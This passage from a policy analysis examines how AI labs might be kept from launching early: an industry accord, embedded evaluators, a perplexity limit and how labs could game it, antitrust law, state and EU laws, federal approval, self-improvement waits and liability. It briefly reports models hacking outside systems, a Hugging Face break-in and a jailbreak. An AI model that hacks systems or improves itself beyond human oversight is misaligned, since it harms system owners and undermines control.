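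The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because outsiders are supposed to check the controls. It also addresses a weakness in how companies handle internal warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that receives such warnings directly would make them harder to ignore. But the six companies set no limit on speed and didn't say how good the controls must be, so a company with weak rules could still pass every audit.

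### Evaluators inside the building

The evaluators that Amodei proposed would do more than ordinary auditors. They would have ongoing access similar to an employee's, report incidents, and examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished products. Fudenberg and Koh suggested evaluators like these as a remedy for secrecy. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

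Karpf doubts this can work without the government. Amodei compares the evaluators with the supervisors who sit inside some banks, but a bank has to let its supervisors in and can face heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk, many will eventually apply to join the company. If the labs pay them equally well, the evaluators will depend on the people they are judging. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

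Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. American law already required listed companies to have an outside audit, but Andersen still had strong reasons to please Enron, which chose it and also paid it for consulting. A legal mandate for AI evaluators would therefore not be enough if each lab could pick and pay its own, which is a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's. The nuclear industry came closer to solving this problem by having all the utilities fund one inspectorate.

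Evaluators without legal power can still embarrass a company by publishing what they find. METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic would attract attention if it sent evaluators away. But evaluators' influence depends heavily on how much they are allowed to publish, and METR's report on Anthropic contained redactions.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of its models as a first step, and acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will exceed until the field has reached a specific goal, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Because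 the limit would apply to every lab, none would lose ground to the others by obeying it.

The line would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. To measure perplexity, researchers show the model some text it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that really did come next. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the standard calculation, whose result is also known as log-perplexity:

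L = −(1 / N) × (sum of ln p over all the tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and a lower L means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-half would have an L of 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that models will gain further transformative abilities at an L of around 0.68 to 0.7.

Companies can't simply compare these scores, because they cut text into tokens differently. The program that does the cutting is called a tokenizer. Suppose two labs' models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well overall, but one lab's tokenizer cuts it into more pieces:

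| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Sum of −ln p for the whole text | 200 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity (per token) | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

Under a limit of 0.7 per token, Lab B would have to stop and Lab A could continue, although neither model is better. Real labs would face the same problem. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would put Anthropic's models much closer to the threshold. Several OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy.

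The usual adjustment is in the table's last row. It divides by the number of bytes, which is the same for everyone:

Bits per byte = (N / B) × L / ln 2

B is the number of bytes. This removes most of the problem, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) calls it a "myth" that bits per byte is completely independent of the tokenizer. One reason is that a tokenizer could split the same sentence in several ways. A model gives a little probability to each split, but the calculation counts only one.

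The labs would also have to agree on the test text. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than novels, and a model that has already seen the text will look better than it is. A shared text might solve this if the labs trusted someone to keep it secret.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Even a perfectly fair perplexity score would capture only part of a model's ability, because perplexity measures pre-training and labs improve their models a great deal afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although nearly three years separate them. OpenAI could have obeyed a perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level for that whole period and still launched most of its improvements, including models that reason before they answer.

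Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models improve without lower perplexity, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, later ones scored 6.9 points higher per year on a combined index of abilities. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If frontier labs are similar, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, though the plausible range for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to frontier labs, and labs that could no longer improve pre-training would presumably put more effort into everything else.

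A lab could also cheat by giving a capable model a high perplexity. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, however capable it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks labs could easily raise perplexity while hardly harming the abilities they care about, and would rather limit computing power or require a delay before launch. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures are even easier to game.

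Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and hoped other companies would follow. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, even if the scores are not yet comparable between labs, because each lab's own trend would be informative. Getting the labs to agree on a measure is a larger difficulty, because each will probably prefer one that leaves its own models further from the limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken staff through three proposals for pacing that the industry has discussed.

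### Does good practice spread?

Amodei has a more hopeful theory of competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Recruits drive this race. He says rivals became interested in a responsible practice after candidates chose Anthropic because of it. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and that other labs can also adopt safety methods once someone publishes them. He admits that the theory works best for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

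The history of safety frameworks fits this theory fairly well. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such documents, and at a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish them. Government pressure may have mattered more than the wish to attract recruits and customers.

Restricting access to models with strong hacking abilities also spread in 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos to OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's restriction was narrower, so this looks like partial imitation at best. The accord's call for outside auditors came only weeks after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, but an audit is a smaller concession than giving outsiders the access an employee has.

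Other practices did not spread. OpenAI left its text watermark unused although Google had deployed one, and Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI published its perplexity scores in November, but Anthropic had not published its own by the end of the month. If Amodei's theory is right, the praise OpenAI received should eventually lead Anthropic to do so, which makes this a useful case to watch.

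Practices that weaken safety can spread as well. Anthropic added a clause about careless rivals to its policy in 2024, and OpenAI had one six months later. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied it, and the same caution applies to the examples of good practices spreading.

Labs have most readily copied documents and tests, which cost little compared with a launch. They have been slower to copy anything that could lose them users or time. One would expect this if companies value praise from recruits and journalists, but usually less than several weeks at the front of the market. Amodei's evidence concerns rivals' interest in a practice, and he doesn't say how many later adopted it.

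Karpf objects to letting any company shape the rules for its own industry. He argues that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, which already does most of what it wants the government to require, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. The 2026 policy revision is good evidence for that prediction, though the November delay is some evidence against it. Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is less fair, since Amodei is also asking for binding legislation. A rule can benefit both Anthropic and the public, so a better test is whether it would still be worth having if another company had proposed it.

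### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without weighing their benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed not to launch a new model before June, customers could argue that the companies had limited output and sue for three times their losses.

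Safety is an unreliable defence against an antitrust claim. An American engineers' association once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let an industry decide for itself that competition is too dangerous. The AI labs' case for slowing down together is similar enough that a court might reject it too.

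Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The companies settled without admitting guilt. But even an agreement that helps outsiders can bring an expensive investigation. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government's, then dropped the case within months.

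Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition. So labs can probably share test methods and incident reports if they don't discuss prices or launch dates. They can also lobby the government together, so the July letter was safe. A shared perplexity limit would be riskier, because its purpose is to hold back better products.

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. That support has to be formal. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and approval gave the companies no immunity, so a president's praise for self-policing wouldn't protect AI companies that secretly agreed on a launch schedule. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor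 voluntary agreements whose members gain a defence against competition claims. The Justice Department can announce that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue.

Competition law is a real obstacle to AI labs agreeing to slow down together. But it doesn't stop a lab from slowing down by itself, so it is a poor excuse for skipping a week of tests.

### Promises with consequences

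A company that breaks a public promise can face a lawsuit for deceiving people, even if it made the promise voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can bring such cases, and Karpf cites the agency's former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks it could do much more with its existing powers. Precise promises make these cases easier to bring. If OpenAI secretly lowered its safeguards to match a rival's, it would break its commitment to announce the change. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise if it said only that it "may adjust" its requirements, or that it supports safety research.

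Anthropic's stock market listing adds another possible penalty. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, including statements about the checks a company makes before each release. But they can recover only what they lost on the shares, so buyers at the listing price have little to claim while the price stays above $83. Any payment would go to investors, not to the victims of a bad launch.

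The board committee may prove to be the most useful part of the accord. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no serious effort to monitor a risk central to the business, or who ignore clear warnings about it. Boeing's shareholders brought such a case over the 737 MAX, arguing that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and settled it for $237.5 million. Directors who receive regular reports from safety teams and auditors will find it harder to claim they didn't know about a risk.

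## Laws that change the payoff from an early launch

A law can set the same rule for every competitor, unlike a company's promises, which the company can rewrite and which don't bind its rivals. Governments have passed or considered four main kinds of measure, and each affects a different part of the decision to launch.

| Measure | What changes for the company | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders are more likely to notice skipped precautions | Laws in California, New York and the European Union |
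| Approval before launch | Rivals have to wait too | Federal action in the summer of 2026, in part |
| Waiting period before internal use | A new model speeds up the company's research later | Amodei's proposal of November 2026 |
| Liability and insurance | The company pays for more of the harm | Mostly proposals |

### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

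| Law | Status | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
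| EU rules for general-purpose AI | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect weights, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

SB 53 requires a company to write its own framework, and the state can fine the company for not following it. The law doesn't set how long a company must test. The fines give some force to promises that used to be voluntary, but a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less from the start.

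The American fines are tiny for a large lab. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. In the first worked example, a week of testing cost the company $25 million in profit, so a $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to wait, even if the fine were guaranteed. The European fine could reach $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, and a 2.1% chance of paying that much would outweigh the $25 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies only four months ago. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which might cost more than the fine.

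Disclosure may do more by informing customers, prosecutors and shareholders. But SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day of the launch, so customers can't compare test results beforehand and reward a lab for taking longer.

These laws also leave out many of the harms that have already led to lawsuits. SB 53 focuses on single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Californian and the European requirements, uses a similar threshold. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicidal thoughts would not reach it. Even for catastrophic risks, OpenAI defines its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then has to document its reasons, including what might make them invalid.

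Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed the worst ones. He says reports from the labs would help lawmakers write better rules later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation.

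### Approval, one company at a time

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), it directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As Just Security points out, the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create such a requirement.

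Giving the government 30 days of access to a model needn't delay its launch by 30 days. A lab could hand over a nearly finished model while it completes its own tests, though the government would then have to check any later changes.

The administration soon went further than the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The restrictions also covered foreign employees in the United States, according to Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), a Chinese report. Anthropic had to withdraw both models. By late June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some cyber-defence organisations and operators of critical infrastructure,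 but Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" on social media and said the government had asked for the limit. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. If the model raised OpenAI's sales by 5%, as in the earlier example, those 12 days postponed about $66 million in revenue.

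The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Its author, Adam Conner, also described them this way in Lawfare. The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers.

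The government removed Anthropic's models but let rivals go on selling theirs, so Anthropic lost ground just as it would have by pausing alone. The removal was also hard to predict, because the government had set no threshold for how dangerous a model could be. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, had apparently prompted the decision after Amazon reported it.

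A penalty encourages care only if care makes the penalty less likely. A precaution that costs C is worth taking to avoid a penalty F if

(q₀ − q₁) × F > C

Here q₀ is the chance of the penalty without the precaution and q₁ is the chance with it. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a lab $100 million. If more testing lowers the chance of withdrawal from 10% to 2%, the lab should spend up to $8 million on it. If the chance is 10% either way, the lab has no reason to test because of the threat and may do better to spend the money on lobbying. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, American developers must expect that the government can suspend their main products with little warning.

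### A more predictable system

Amodei's June proposal compares frontier models to aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, and there would be protections against political favouritism. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

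In November he extended the plan to cover work inside the labs. His outline of a law, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. After a "well-defined administrative process", the government could stop the training or internal use as well as a launch. This would close a gap, since rules about launches could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

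Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls, because risk assessment is still so poor. Aviation regulation is also an awkward precedent, because American regulators let Boeing's 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. An AI agency would need its own experts and access to models to avoid depending on the labs as those regulators depended on Boeing.

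A law that made every lab wait for approval could help the labs as well as the public, because no lab would have to fear a rival launching first.

Congress has passed none of this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but that Democrats will control both chambers from January. They may still face White House opposition. Another dispute is whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

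### A wait before a model can help build the next one

Amodei also proposes a waiting period during which a lab could not use a much stronger model to improve the abilities of later models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. Anthropic says it will experiment with a 14-day version after training each model that advances the frontier.

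The lab would lose less than 90 days of progress, because its researchers could continue with the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast, a wait of W days costs the lab

W × (1 − 1/g) days

If a model speeds up research by 25%, a 90-day wait sets research back 18 days and a 14-day wait sets it back about three. The rule would slow a lab more as models became more useful to its researchers.

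Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much these waits would delay two milestones. The estimates assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
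| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland acknowledges that the assumption about small improvements is also generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater" abilities, so a lab might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The same forecasters estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low.

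In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during the waits.

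The waiting period wouldn't directly delay launches. A lab could sell its new model while waiting to use it for research, and would have more chips free for customers. Without a separate testing requirement, the waiting period might make an early launch slightly more attractive.

### Making companies pay for more of the harm

The proposals on liability differ most over what a company should gain by following safety rules. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and both think liability can't ensure safety by itself. According to Huxiu, former White House adviser Dean Ball would instead have the government certify auditors and give companies that pass an audit protection from liability (a safe harbour) and the right to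 sell to the government.

Whether a safe harbour helps depends on how much of the harm companies would otherwise pay for. In the first worked example, assume that enough testing would eventually remove all $320 million of expected harm. A company that bears 10% of the harm launches at once. If a one-week audit removed its liability, the company would choose the audit, because it would save $32 million and lose only $25 million in profit. Society would gain $110 million. But a company that bears half the harm would test for two weeks without the safe harbour and only one week with it, leaving society $30 million worse off.

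Very large harms need a different remedy, because a company can't pay more than it owns. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose a faulty safeguard has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $10 million to the expected harm, but no company could pay for it. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company's expected cost would rise by $10 million, matching the expected harm from the disaster.

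This works only if small accidents come before large ones and have the same causes. Judges would also have to estimate the probability of something that had never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation, but in this example they are 20 times that compensation.

Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, which would make a company pay for some of the risk before it launches, rather than years later in court. The company in the earlier example, with $500 million in assets, wouldn't spend $8 million on a safeguard that halved a 2% chance of an accident. If the law required it to carry $1 billion of cover, the safeguard would be worth buying, because it would cut a premium that matched the risk from $20 million to $10 million.

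Mandatory insurance rewards a safeguard only if the insurer notices it and lowers the price, which is hard with so few past accidents. If no insurer will sell the cover, the requirement becomes a ban. American nuclear law offers a partial solution. Operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a larger accident they all contribute to a shared pool. This provides about $16 billion, but the Fukushima accident in Japan has cost roughly ten times that much. A similar pool for AI would give each lab a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, since it would have to help pay for their accidents. The pool still couldn't cover a pandemic. Stopping a dangerous launch is much more useful in that case than arranging to pay afterwards.

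### Do the rules protect the largest labs?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. His main argument, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is that large labs can absorb the fixed costs while makers of many small custom models can't.

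His argument is plausible if a rule covers every company, because the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of $10 million a year would take 0.025% of revenue at a company that earns $40 billion and 20% at one that earns $50 million. Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that soon afterward websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained market share.

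But Europe's privacy law applied to small companies too. Because of SB 53's revenue threshold, the same $10 million would be at most 2% of a covered company's revenue. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI also wants federal safety requirements to cover only a handful of well-funded labs. Exempting small developers has its own risk, because people can remove the safeguards from a small model they have downloaded.

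Sacks gives no figure for compliance costs, and good evidence about them is scarce. OpenAI describes its compliance with the Californian and European rules in one short document that overlaps with its existing framework. This suggests disclosure adds little cost for a lab that already does the work it has to disclose. Mandatory testing, secure computing and on-site evaluators would cost much more.

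Critics who want regulation also distrust the companies that help write it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, and Karpf both argue against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their suspicion doesn't fit the waiting period well, because delaying much stronger models would hurt the leading lab most. That makes it a strange choice for a company that wants to protect its lead.

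Sacks also asked in September why the labs need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The labs don't need permission, but they can't make their competitors wait unless a law requires it.

### What a fixed delay would cost

A mandatory wait also holds back safe and useful models. Take a four-week wait with the same weekly costs as in the first worked example, $50 million in lost profit and user benefit. The value of the wait depends on how dangerous the model is:

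| Expected harm avoided by the first week of testing | Society's gain from a four-week wait | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | −$125 million | None |
| $160 million | $100 million | Two weeks |
| $1,600 million | $2,800 million | Five weeks |

If competition would otherwise make every lab launch immediately, the rule would be worthwhile even if only one model in 23 were of the most dangerous kind and the rest were of the safest kind. It would add much less if labs already delayed launching their most dangerous models. Regulators could do even better by requiring long tests only for models found to be risky in quick tests.

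Huxiu gives a commercial argument against unpredictable approval. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive and most of the return comes soon after launch, so an unexpected delay can undermine the investment. Strict limits can also restrict the best defensive tools to a few approved organisations.

Approval systems can also become slow. Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. A frontier model held in review for that long would be obsolete well before its release. An AI law could limit delays by setting a deadline for the regulator, though reviewers may then rush as the deadline approaches.

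### Foreign rivals

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the government's limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The administration's framework does little about those competitors. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it takes a hands-off approach to open models and relies on voluntary cooperation that Chinese labs are unlikely to offer.

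The objection is weaker for laws that apply to everyone who sells in a market. The European Union's rules also cover American and Chinese companies that sell there, so a European developer can't escape them by moving abroad if it still wants European customers. Such laws are harder to enforce against models that people can download, and they don't stop a foreign lab from making progress at home.

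Slowing American labs may also slow Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This would offset part of the lead American labs lost, but they don't show that it would offset all of it. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

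The larger the United States' lead over China, the longer it can delay a launch without losing that lead. The best Chinese models are some months behind, so a few weeks of testing before a launch would use up only part of it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.
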